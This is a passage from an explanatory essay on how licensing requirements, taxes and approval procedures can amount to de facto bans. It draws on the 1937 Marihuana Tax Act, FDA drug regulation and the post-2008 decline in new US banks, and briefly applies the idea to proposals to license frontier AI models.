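# How Licensing Rules Can Amount to a Ban, from Banking to AI

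## What is a de facto ban, and how does it differ from a strict license?

A de facto ban is a rule that legally permits an activity but leaves nobody, or nobody in a given class, able to do it. Most often the rule is a license requirement, a tax or an approval procedure. It stops the activity because nobody can meet the standard, the authority never decides, or compliance costs more than the activity earns. Bankers and reactor builders have long complained of such bans. More recently the complaint has spread to artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers and legislators want developers of the most capable systems to obtain a license first. Some of these complaints are right, but others blame a rule for a decline the market would have caused anyway, so the term needs a fairly tight definition.

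### The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937

A clear early example is the Marihuana Tax Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in August 1937. The act did not forbid anyone to grow, sell or buy marijuana, but people who dealt in it had to register with the tax collector and pay a yearly tax: $24 for importers and manufacturers, $3 for ordinary dealers, and $1 for growers, doctors and researchers. Most transfers also required an official order form, which the buyer got from the collector for no more than two cents. On getting the form, the buyer paid a second tax, which was $1 an ounce for registered buyers and $100 per ounce or fraction of an ounce for anyone else.

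*Marihuana Taxing Bill* (1937), the Senate Committee on Finance's report on the bill, put the illicit price at 10 to 25 cents a cigarette. An ounce makes a little over ninety cigarettes, by a yield that the Supreme Court later cited, so the tax of $100 an ounce came to about a dollar a cigarette, or roughly four to eleven times the price. The committee wanted this result because it hoped to make the drug extremely hard to get for people who would smoke it. The Treasury's lawyer, Clinton Hester, told a House committee that the bill did not simply bar such people from buying because a bar might not survive a constitutional challenge. The bill would instead let anyone buy, but charge unregistered buyers the $100 tax.

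Very little lawful trade remained under the Act. In 1967 the country had about 83 registered marijuana dealers, according to government figures that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Minor v. United States* (1969). The President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice wrote in its *Task Force Report* (1967) that although the statute authorized the trade on its face, "for all practical purposes the drug is illegal."

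The case of Timothy Leary, a psychologist famous for advocating LSD, exposed the arrangement. In December 1965 he drove from New York toward Mexico for a holiday with his two teenage children and two other people. Mexican officials apparently refused them entry, and on the way back into Texas an American customs inspector found small amounts of marijuana in the car and on Leary's daughter. A jury convicted Leary of transporting marijuana he knew was smuggled and of transporting it without having paid the transfer tax. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed both convictions in *Leary v. United States* (1969).

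To comply with the tax law, Leary would have had to apply for a form that named him as an unregistered buyer, and the tax service had to keep a copy and show it to state police on request. By 1965 possession was apparently a crime in all fifty states, with exceptions for people such as doctors and researchers, nearly all of whom either registered or needed no form. An application from anybody else therefore came close to a confession. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, and the justices held that it gave Leary a complete defense to the tax charge. They overturned the smuggling conviction for a separate reason. The trial judge had let the jury presume from possession alone that Leary knew the drug was illegally imported, and the justices saw no good evidence that most possessors knew where their marijuana came from.

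The government argued that Leary had run no risk of incriminating himself, because Treasury regulations would have prevented him from getting a form. On its reading, the Act prohibited unregistered people from dealing in marijuana. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the text and the hearings and concluded that Congress had meant such transfers to be "taxed, not forbidden." So for more than thirty years, federal law had allowed anyone to buy marijuana by paying a tax of $100 an ounce, but the government conceded that apparently no unregistered buyer had ever tried to pay it.

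Part of the Act survived *Leary*. Later that year, in *Minor*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had sold marijuana to an undercover agent without an order form. The justices reasoned that no ordinary buyer would produce the form, so the seller faced no real danger of incriminating himself through it, and full compliance meant only that he "cannot sell at all." Congress then replaced the tax with an explicit ban. According to the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission's *History of Marijuana Laws in Ohio*, the Controlled Substances Act prohibited the manufacture, distribution and possession of marijuana in October 1970.

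### From notification to prohibition

A license is an authority's permission to do something that is illegal without it. Registration requires only that a person tell an authority about the activity, and the person may then proceed without its consent. American drug law of the 1960s contained examples of most of the steps between a duty to notify and an outright ban.

The 1937 Act, as Congress wrote it, was at the mild end of the scale for growers and dealers, who could start once they had paid a few dollars and given a name and a place of business. Treasury regulations later made it stricter. An applicant had to satisfy the district director that state law allowed his dealings before the director could register him, which made the registration effectively a license. The Harrison Narcotics Act of 1914, which covered opiates and cocaine, was stricter still, because no one but a registered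 dealer could get its order forms at any price.

A conditional ban is stricter than a license. It prohibits something until someone meets a stated condition, such as proving that a hazard has been solved. LSD and the other hallucinogens were roughly in this position in 1967. According to the President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice, drugstores could not sell them because nobody had yet proven them safe for medical purposes, and the only legitimate users, apart from a religious exception for peyote, were researchers with federal authorization. Heroin was under a nearly total ban, and nobody could lawfully import, make or prescribe it except for limited scientific work.

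This scale sorts rules by their wording, so a de facto ban, which is defined by its effect, has no fixed place on it. Any rule short of prohibition can amount to one. The wording of the 1937 Act seemed mild, but the Act completely closed the lawful market to unregistered buyers.

People easily confuse a de facto ban with a conditional ban, which openly forbids an activity and states what would lift the prohibition. A license whose standard nobody can yet meet has the same practical result, but anyone reading the statute would think that the activity was allowed. A conditional ban is more candid, so legislators who vote for one know that they are stopping something, while those who vote for the license may sincerely believe that they are only supervising it.

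### A test in three parts

A rule is a de facto ban if all three of these statements are true of it:

1. The law permits the activity.
2. Almost nobody in the affected class can carry it on.
3. The rule is the cause.

The Harrison Act was harsh, but by this test it was not a de facto ban. Dealers had to register and pay a yearly tax, and producers and importers had to fix tax stamps to their packages. With few exceptions, every sale needed an official order form, and both sides had to keep copies for two years. Selling without the form carried five to twenty years in prison. Yet about 400,000 dealers were registered in 1967, by the figures in *Minor*, and the authorities reported only four of them for narcotics violations that year. Because so many dealers could work under it, the Act was a strict license. It would still have been one if it had driven some of them out of business, as long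 as others of the same kind carried on.

The test includes the word "almost" because real rules leave a few people in business. A rule that leaves 83 marijuana dealers in a country of about 200 million people is still a de facto ban.

It is difficult to show that a licensing rule itself prevented people from acting lawfully. The case that the 1937 Act did this to unregistered buyers of marijuana is strong but not conclusive. The tax multiplied the price several times over, and the order form exposed buyers to the state police. But that exposure was dangerous only because state law made possession a crime, as it would have without the federal tax. The federal and state rules together prevented lawful purchases. Even one person's reasons can be hard to separate. Leary testified that he considered the tax an illegal burden on religion, that he did not believe the government would let him pay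 it, and that he feared an investigation if he tried.

The case is much weaker for medical marijuana. The Senate Committee on Finance reported that only 4 in every 10,000 prescriptions contained the drug in the year before the Act, that its effects varied too much from patient to patient, and that doctors had many better substitutes. Mack and Joy (2000), in *Marijuana as Medicine?*, agree that doctors had largely switched to opiates and barbiturates by the 1930s. But they also describe the Act's procedures as "a formidable bureaucracy" that few doctors or drug companies were willing to deal with, and they date the end of the drug's standing as a prescription medicine to 1942, when it was removed from the United States Pharmacopoeia, the standard compendium of medicines. The 1967 commission explained the handful of registrations more simply, by saying that the drug had no accepted medical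 use.

Under the Harrison Act, dealers in opiates also had to register, pay a yearly fee and handle order forms, and hundreds of thousands did so because patients needed the drugs. Paperwork alone, then, does not explain why marijuana vanished from medicine. The comparison is imperfect, since the same paperwork discourages prescribing more when a doctor prescribes a drug only once in several years, and the Marihuana Tax Act may well have ended what little medical use remained. It may also have prevented uses that would not show up in prescription counts. The American Medical Association opposed the bill partly because it expected the law to impede research into new medical applications. On this evidence the Marihuana Tax Act, together with state law, was a de facto ban on recreational buying and one cause, though probably not the main one, of the end of medical use. Other cases, such as the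 collapse in the number of new American banks, are harder to judge.

### Partial bans and unintended bans

The same statute can be a ban for some people and a minor nuisance for others, so anyone who applies the test has to name the affected class first. That class may be everyone or only newcomers. From 1976 the federal government supplied marijuana to a few seriously ill patients under a special program, and officials had approved 28 people by the time the Public Health Service closed it in 1991. According to Mack and Joy, the thirteen who were already receiving the drug kept their supply and the others got nothing. The government closed that program openly, but a licensing rule can shut out newcomers less visibly, by setting terms that established firms already meet and new ones cannot. The number of firms still operating would look normal for years, so detecting such a ban requires counting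 new entrants.

A ban may also apply to only one form of an activity. The 1937 Act covered a plant that farmers also grew for rope and oil, but the Senate Committee on Finance expected no harm to that industry. It excluded hemp fiber from the definition of marijuana, and it cut the growers' tax from $5 a year to $1 after hearing that the larger sum would burden small producers. In *United States v. Kahriger* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court listed other federal taxes that were plainly meant to curtail what they taxed, including those on colored margarine and on paper money issued by state banks. Margarine makers could still sell an undyed product, and state banks could still take deposits. Such a ban matters less when the permitted forms are good substitutes for the forbidden one.

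The taxes in that list were intended to suppress what they taxed, and the courts let them stand. In *United States v. Sanchez* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the marijuana tax, holding that a tax is not invalid merely because it deters the taxed activity or raises negligible revenue. An intended de facto ban lets legislators suppress something when open prohibition is legally doubtful, and Hester was unusually frank about this in his testimony. An unintended one arises when rulemakers expect people to comply but misjudge whether they can. If the 1937 Act did drive out the last medical use, that was probably unintended, since Congress charged doctors only $1 a year and exempted their prescriptions from the order forms.

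The three-part test does not depend on what legislators intended, because a dealer who cannot trade is out of business either way. Their intent matters a good deal afterward, because legislators who see that a rule has stopped an activity may amend it if they never meant to do so, but will count it as a success if they did.

### Terms from AI policy

Proposals to license AI raise the same questions but use their own technical terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the term applies to newer models as the field advances. Developers train such a model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. The unit for counting these calculations is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above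 which legal duties apply. Legislators write it as a power of ten, such as 10^26 FLOP, which is a one followed by twenty-six zeros.

A licensing authority could require a developer to make a safety case before training or releasing a frontier model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If no developer could yet make a convincing one, the requirement would be a de facto ban on building frontier models, even if the statute called it a license.

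## How can a license requirement stop an activity that the law allows?

A license requirement can stop a lawful activity in at least five ways, most of which work even if the authority never refuses a license. American drug approval illustrates several of them, and economists have argued over it for half a century. A 1938 law barred companies from selling a new drug until they had sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it was safe. After the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in 1962. These also required proof that the drug worked and gave the FDA control over tests on patients.

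### Five routes to a ban

The simplest way to stop a legal activity through licensing is to set a standard that nobody can meet. Seidman (1977) pointed out in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that no drug strong enough to be useful is perfectly safe, so an absolute standard of safety would keep every drug off the market. The head of the FDA told a House committee in 1964 that his agency would have had to remove insulin if it had used the dictionary definition of "safety". The 1962 standard of proof was also close to impossible to meet if taken literally. A statistician who advised the FDA told Seidman that none of the trials he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards of design. Drugs reached the market because officials read the law with some leniency, and stricter officials could have turned the same law into a ban. Requiring a safety case for a frontier model would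 leave officials with the same kind of discretion.

An authority can also stop a lawful activity by withholding its decision. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling its drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period, normally sixty days and at most 180. The 1962 amendments removed the deadline, and after that the FDA could keep a drug off the market by doing nothing. The average approval took about seven months in 1962 and twenty-seven months after 1967, according to admittedly crude figures in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978).

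The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official had the power to block heart drugs, and that he distrusted whatever the companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs. Meanwhile, British doctors could prescribe practolol and oxprenolol, which suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not tolerate the similar drug sold in the United States. But the caution had some justification, since doctors discovered further side effects after the two drugs went on sale in Britain.

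Fixed compliance costs are a third obstacle. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for an anesthetic in 1968. A company has to do much of this work whether it expects a thousand patients or a million. It may never recover the cost of a drug for a rare disease, so it may not develop the drug at all, and the FDA never has to reject it. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies moved toward bigger markets after the 1962 amendments. The average drug category in which they launched an important new product accounted for 1.8 percent of all prescriptions before the amendments and 3.5 percent afterward.

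Rules about capital, insurance or prices can make a license worthless to its holder. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) gave the example of savings and loan companies, which take deposits and lend mainly for housing. A new company was not allowed to pay depositors more than the going local rate. A newcomer without a reputation has little else to offer them, so the rule removed its best way to grow. A capital requirement reduces the return to a bank's owners by making them put up more of the money behind each loan. An insurance requirement makes a license worthless if the premium exceeds the profit, or if no insurer will sell the policy.

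Finally, a licensed firm may depend on others who are free to refuse it service, such as a bank, an insurer or the operator of an electricity grid. Some makers of approved drugs faced a mild version of this when several states that paid for poor patients' medicines kept lists of the drugs they would normally cover. By Peltzman's count, Illinois listed 31 of the 113 new compounds that companies introduced from 1964 to 1970, and California listed 33. The lists were not a ban, because the companies could still sell to everybody else, but they would have been close to one if the states had been the only buyers.

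A provider's refusal to serve a firm is evidence of a de facto ban only if the law requires the firm to have that service or regulators have pressured the provider. A bank that turns away a customer because it expects the customer to default is making an ordinary commercial decision.

### The applicant's calculation

All five obstacles affect the same decision, which is whether a license is worth the cost of seeking it. A firm can estimate the value of applying, in today's money, like this:

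value = −A − h(1−(1+r)^−T)/r + p(1+r)^−T(π−c)/r

Here A is the cost of preparing the application, which the firm pays upfront and cannot recover. The yearly holding cost, h, covers staff, premises and equipment while the firm waits, and T is the waiting time in years. The chance of approval is p. If approved, the firm earns a yearly profit of π before compliance costs and spends c a year on compliance. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the firm could earn by investing its money elsewhere.

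The middle term adds up the holding costs over the wait, counting later payments for less because the firm can invest the money in the meantime. In the last term, (π−c)/r is the value of a license when it arrives, if the profits then continue indefinitely. The formula multiplies that value by p, because the license may never arrive, and by (1+r)^−T, because the firm has to wait for it. A firm that cares only about the average outcome applies when the total is above zero.

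Suppose an application costs $20 million and each year of waiting costs $10 million. Once licensed, the business would earn $30 million a year and spend $5 million of that on compliance. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the license would be worth $250 million when granted. With a one-year wait and a 90 percent chance of approval, the firm would spend $29.1 million in present value for expected profits of $204.5 million, so applying would be worth about $175 million. With a five-year wait and a 30 percent chance, it would spend $57.9 million for expected profits of $46.6 million. Firms in that position would lose about $11 million on average by applying, so none would apply, even though three in ten would have been approved.

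| Value of applying, in $ millions | 90 percent chance of approval | 30 percent chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| One-year wait | +175 | +39 |
| Five-year wait | +82 | −11 |

In this example, neither the delay nor the poor odds alone would have deterred the firm. With a 30 percent chance of approval, it would still apply if it expected an answer within about four years. But even a firm certain of approval would not apply if it expected to wait more than about eleven years.

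Each route to a ban changes some part of the formula. An impossible standard sets p to zero. If the authority never decides, a firm that stays ready forever loses $120 million. Heavy compliance costs raise c, and they can keep the firm out even when they are less than its profit. With a one-year wait and a 90 percent chance of approval, the firm won't apply if compliance takes more than about $26.4 million of its $30 million profit. Price and capital rules mostly lower π. If the firm also needs a third party's consent, p must include the chance of getting it.

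Grabowski and colleagues reported figures for several of these terms in drug development. Developing a new drug cost about $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. In the 1950s about one in three of the compounds that companies tested on patients reached the market, and by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did. Companies themselves dropped some of the compounds that didn't. Together with the longer approval times, these changes made a new drug a much worse investment, though regulation was only one of the reasons.

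The formula doesn't account for a firm's option to withdraw partway through, which makes applying less risky than the formula implies. But it also leaves out that investors often dislike uncertainty, and a firm may not know its chances well enough to estimate p.

### Why refusal rates understate a ban

An authority that deters every firm from applying has no refusals to report. Its record is more misleading when some firms still apply, because those are the firms most likely to be approved. Imagine a hundred firms with the costs and profits above, of which twenty have a 90 percent chance of approval and eighty have a 30 percent chance. If the wait is five years, only the twenty apply. The authority licenses about eighteen of them and refuses two, so its refusal rate is 10 percent and it appears generous. But about twenty-four of the eighty firms that didn't apply would have qualified.

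Now suppose the authority cuts the wait to one year but keeps the same standard. All hundred firms apply, about forty-two get licenses, and the refusal rate rises to 58 percent. More than twice as many firms are in business, but anyone who judged the authority by its refusals would think it had become much harsher.

Refusals are more informative where applying is easy. American law required interstate trucking and bus companies to hold a federal certificate, and Stigler's figures show about 43,000 new applications between 1944 and 1959. Over the same years, the number of carriers in operation fell from 21,044 to 15,923. Some of the applications may have come from established carriers that wanted more routes, and mergers may explain part of the fall, but many people were clearly willing to apply. In drugs, where an application could fill 167 volumes, the missing entrants leave far less trace,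 so researchers have to estimate how many would have entered without the rule.

### Why officials drift toward refusal

A licensing official can err by approving something harmful or by keeping out something good. The public mostly notices harmful approvals. Although the FDA never approved thalidomide, the drug's makers had given American doctors over 2.5 million tablets for supposed experiments, and ten women who took them early in pregnancy had deformed babies. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who had kept the drug off the market. When a good drug arrives late, the patients it would have helped usually do not know they have lost anything.

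Congress reinforced this difference. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that hearings criticizing the approval of a drug had been too frequent to count, but that he could not find one in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve. When Peltzman told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that the amendments were depriving patients of useful drugs, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged him to "name one, just one significant drug entity" that was sold in Britain but not in America. Peltzman had mentioned the two British heart drugs, but much of his argument concerned drugs that nobody could name because companies had never developed them.

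An official in this position has little reason to refuse an application outright when he can ask for another study. Asking looks responsible and has no downside for him, but it makes the applicant wait longer.

Many people in Washington believed that the FDA was under pressure to approve drugs rather than refuse them. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that industry's influence on the agency was a thousand times greater than that of consumer groups. In 1974 eleven FDA scientists said that their superiors backed them when they recommended approval and harassed them when they raised doubts. A federal investigation later found that managers had sidelined reviewers who were hostile to the drug companies, though it concluded that the managers had acted on their own beliefs and that industry did not dominate the agency. The shift had practical results, and William Wardell, a pharmacologist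 and one of the agency's main critics, told senators in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly. So determined managers can resist the tendency to refuse, although these managers faced hearings and investigations for doing so.

Seidman observed that people will spend almost any sum to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little on making mines safer, because nobody knows in advance which miners the safety measures would save. By the same reasoning, officials will tend to be too lenient, rather than too cautious, when the harm from an approval would be scattered and hard to trace.

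### Peltzman's estimate of the missing drugs

Peltzman tried to count the drugs that the 1962 amendments had prevented. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs containing a compound not previously sold) a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared under the old law, he fitted an equation to data for 1948 to 1962. The equation predicted each year's new drugs from the earlier volume of prescriptions, earlier spending on doctors and the number of compounds already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 a year. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall, about 25 drugs a year, to the amendments.

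A shortfall in new drugs might be welcome if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they would have bought less of a new drug as they learned its real worth, but he found that demand had barely fallen. Using the American Medical Association's reviews, he also questioned 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as unproven or poor value compared with a cheaper alternative, but only 9 of 94 from the years after the amendments. This was his best evidence that the law had improved the selection of drugs, but he judged that the difference could be due to chance. He also judged that the money wasted on bad drugs had fallen only in proportion to the benefit from new drugs in general. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent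 tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year.

The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed in 22 years. The first point is weak, because Peltzman's equation accounts for the earlier decline. The second depends on who decides which drugs are important, and Peltzman said an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant drop. Senator Nelson made a better objection: he doubted that sales could measure a drug's value when doctors often prescribed badly. If he was right, Peltzman's dollar figures are unreliable, though the count of missing drugs is unaffected.

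The most damaging reply to Peltzman came from Grabowski and colleagues, who agreed that regulation had done harm. They pointed out that he had blamed the amendments for everything his equation could not explain. But companies might also have been running out of easy discoveries, thalidomide had made doctors and manufacturers more cautious whatever the law required, and better science had made safety testing more thorough and expensive. To separate the effect of the amendments from these other causes, they compared the United States with Britain, which was exposed to the same causes but did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain.

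They estimated from the difference that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase. This is probably an underestimate, because they treated the entire British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies designed many drugs for the American market. The amendments therefore seem to have been a major cause of the American decline, but Peltzman's claim that they caused all of it goes beyond his evidence.

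In either case, the rules were a strict license for the industry as a whole, since about sixteen new drugs a year were still approved, but they were much closer to a de facto ban for makers of new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

### Why incumbents survive, and whether they write the rules

Unlike an applicant, a firm that already holds a license has no application to pay for, no wait and no risk of refusal, so it stays in business as long as π exceeds c. Suppose a new rule raises the compliance cost in the earlier example from $5 million to $27 million a year. The incumbent still makes $3 million a year after that cost, which has a present value of $30 million. An entrant with a one-year wait and a 90 percent chance of approval would lose about $4.5 million by applying. If the lack of new rivals then lets the incumbent earn another $22 million a year, those earnings fully offset its higher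 compliance cost.

A large incumbent can also spread a fixed compliance cost over more sales than a newcomer can. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that as the costs and risks of developing drugs rose, innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. Legislators often help established firms more directly, by exempting them from conditions that newcomers must meet. When federal licensing of interstate trucking began in the 1930s, existing operators could claim a certificate under a grandfather clause. By October 1936 they had filed about 82,000 of the first 84,000 applications.

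Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought that such results were usually intended. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which works mainly for its benefit. An industry prefers control over entry to a cash subsidy because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to restrict entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. He thought voters tolerate such restrictions because each voter loses too little for learning about them to be worth the effort.

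Stigler's evidence was uneven. He examined the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Limits were stricter where railroads depended on short hauls, on which trucks competed best, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. States with better roads also tended to set looser limits. Concern about highway damage alone could explain that pattern, but not the other two. He also tested whether states licensed an occupation earlier if its members were numerous and concentrated in cities. Most of the estimates were too imprecise to support the theory, and Stigler admitted that the results were "not robust."

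A critique in ProMarket, published for the article's fiftieth anniversary, lists five weaknesses, the first being that Stigler overclaims. The drug amendments are a good example of what his theory has trouble explaining. Peltzman found that they had not hurt the drug companies, but he found it hard to see them as a disguised cartel and could identify no gain to producers that offset the patients' loss. The amendments grew out of Senate hearings hostile to the industry and passed because of thalidomide. Large companies coped with them better than small ones, but that does not show that large companies wanted them.

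Regulation can also favor small firms, as Stigler's own data show. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators. People who have not yet entered the industry have the least influence, since they have no employees or customers to speak up for them.

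Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a milder version of Stigler's theory that Peltzman later proposed, in which a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition, because established firms can bear its costs more easily than small innovators. This version fits the drug evidence better than Stigler's original claim. It also means incumbents' profits are poor evidence of who wanted a rule, since a rule that legislators passed to protect the public can keep out newcomers just as effectively as one an industry lobbied for.

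## Did regulation or the market stop the opening of new American banks?

Almost no new American banks opened in the years after the financial crisis of 2007–08. New regulations and market conditions both seem to have contributed. Many bankers blamed the regulations, but a deep recession and near-zero interest rates also made new banks a poor investment at the time. A 2009 rule that lengthened the probation period for new banks probably mattered little, though bankers often blamed it. The effect of the other rules is still uncertain.

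### The fall in new charters

A group that wants to start a bank needs a charter, a license from either a state or the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). To accept insured deposits, it also needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails.

Using mostly FDIC data, *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) counted an average of 185 de novo (newly founded) banks a year from 1960 to 2006 and fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014), which excluded new subsidiaries of existing banking companies, counted 145 new banks in 2006 but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. According to *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik, 2015), the only bank to open in 2013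 was the Bank of Bird-in-Hand, which served the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania.

Earlier slumps were milder. New charters fell to 28 in 1993 and 25 in 1994 but soon recovered. From 1984 to 1992, while about 1,800 banks and savings institutions failed, investors founded an average of 196 new ones a year. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, quotes that average from a letter by two bankers' groups.

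Slightly more banks are opening now than in the worst years. BauerFinancial's *De Novo Banks Gain Momentum* (2026) lists seven openings in the first half of 2026. *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens* (Reosti, 2026) counts a September opening as only the seventh of the year, so the two sources probably define a new bank differently.

| Period | New banks | Source |
|---|---|---|
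| 1960–2006 | 185 a year | Jones and colleagues |
| 2006 | 145 | Adams and Gramlich |
| 2010–2015 | 4 in total | Adams and Gramlich |
| 2010–2024 | under 7 a year | Jones and colleagues |
| 2023 | 9 | Jones and colleagues |
| 2023 | 6 | BauerFinancial |
| 2024 | 6 | BauerFinancial |
| 2025 | 4 | BauerFinancial |
| January–June 2026 | 7 | BauerFinancial |

Mergers and failures have also left fewer existing banks to compare new ones with. But in the best year of each upswing before the crisis, new banks equaled around 2.5 percent of all banks. The country had 4,205 insured banks in the third quarter of 2026, according to Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses* (2026), so a comparable year now would bring about 105 new banks.

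### What changed in the rules

New banks had long faced higher capital requirements and more frequent examinations for their first three years. In August 2009, the FDIC (2009) extended this period to seven years. During that time, examiners would visit every twelve months, and the bank would need the FDIC's consent before making any material change to its business plan. The FDIC explained that young banks made up an outsized share of the failures in 2008 and 2009. Most of those young banks had failed in their fourth to seventh years, after the special supervision ended.

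The change in capital requirements was probably the most expensive part. A new bank now had to keep core capital, which is mainly its owners' money, at 8 percent of its assets for seven years, according to Goodwin's *FDIC Issues Letter Extending Supervisory Procedures for De Novo FDIC-Supervised Depository Institutions* (2009). The bankers' groups complained that founders had to raise the money for all seven years at the start. They said a bank that expected to have $500 million in assets by its seventh year needed $40 million before it opened.

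The FDIC withdrew the extension in April 2016. Two of its directors, Eberley and Pearce (2016), reported in *Rescission of Memorandum entitled Deposit Insurance Application Processing* that the number of problem banks had fallen from 884 at the end of 2010 to 203. They also argued that newer capital, liquidity and lending rules for all banks had made the special rules unnecessary.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis, began to take effect in July 2010, and many of the newer rules followed it. The FDIC counted 157 final rules and programs that applied to community banks between 2008 and 2019, or about one every 28 days. In a survey of community bankers that McCord and colleagues cite, the median bank's compliance staff had grown from one person to two within three years of the Act. *How to encourage de novo bank formation*, published by ICBA,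 a trade group for small banks, puts the capital needed to open a bank at $25 million to $30 million, up from $7 million to $9 million. It blames Dodd-Frank for the increase, although inflation accounts for some of it.

The costs of regulation are hard to find in banks' accounts. At small banks, spending on staff, premises and other overheads did not rise as a share of assets between 2007 and 2013. The accounts do not separate compliance costs from other overheads, so compliance costs may have risen while other costs fell. The accounts also cover only banks that opened, and overheads do not include the cost of raising extra capital.

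### How much low interest rates explain

Low interest rates hurt a new bank more than an old one. An established bank still earns interest on loans it made when rates were higher, but a new bank has no old loans and keeps much more of its money in overnight funds. Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found that the correlation between interest margins and the federal funds rate (the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers) was 0.92 for new banks and 0.65 for established small banks.

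To estimate how many banks would have opened under the old rules, they used records for about 3,100 counties from 1976 to 2013. Their model assumes that a bank opens in a county in a given year if its founders expect a profit, which they represent as:

β₁X + β₂i + β₃r + β₄R + ε > 0

X stands for local demand, including population, income and growth, i for the federal funds rate, and r for the credit records of local borrowers. R is a set of variables, one for each major change in banking law, that switch from 0 to 1 when the law passes and stay there. The last one switches in 2010, when Dodd-Frank passed. The β terms measure how strongly each factor affects entry, and ε covers everything else.

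The model predicts 136 new banks for 2006, close to the actual 145. It predicts 34 with the economy and interest rates of 2013 but the 2010 switch turned off. Poor market conditions would therefore have caused 75 percent of the decline even if the rules had not changed. Most other versions of the model gave between 61 and 86 percent.

The other 25 percent does not measure the effect of regulation. When Adams and Gramlich restored the good conditions of 2006 and turned the 2010 switch on, the model predicted only nine new banks, a fall of 94 percent. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because many of the same banks would have been stopped by either cause alone. Of the 136 predicted banks, market conditions alone would have stopped 102, and whatever changed in 2010 would have stopped 127, so either one would have been enough to stop at least 93.

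The 2010 switch also captures any other lasting change from around that time, such as investors' greater fear of risk. Adams and Gramlich therefore concluded that regulation alone could have caused between none and 93 percent of the decline. They were more careful than Peltzman was with the drug amendments.

Even the 75 percent figure depends on a debatable assumption. The main model uses the logarithm of the interest rate, so a drop from 1 percent to 0.1 percent counts as much as one from 10 percent to 1 percent. When Adams and Gramlich used the plain rate to get a deliberately low estimate, the market's share of the decline fell below 61 percent.

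### The Richmond Fed studies

McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that the number of American banks fell by 14 percent between 2007 and 2013 because hardly any new ones opened, while banks failed and merged at about the usual rate. With normal entry, the country would have lost 269 banks instead of 836. Bankers who blame regulation often cite this research, which came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, and an opinion piece in American Banker, *What dearth of new banks means for the industry's future*, took it to suggest that regulation had played a significant role. But the paper's main finding is how much the lack of new banks contributed to the decline, and it does not explain why so few opened.

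McCord and colleagues wrote a year later that it was unclear whether compliance costs were a driving factor in the lack of new banks. But they found a weakness in the interest-rate explanation. Banks' net interest income was about as high as in the recovery after the 2001 recession, and higher than after the recession of 1981–82, yet many more banks opened in both of those recoveries. They also noted that, taken literally, Adams and Gramlich's model predicted almost no new banks even if the economy and interest rates returned to their 2006 levels. They reasoned that if low rates and weak demand were to blame, entry should recover when rates and demand did.

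### Checks that work in any industry

Statistical models like these need decades of data, which few industries have. Simpler comparisons can also help separate a rule's effect from the market's.

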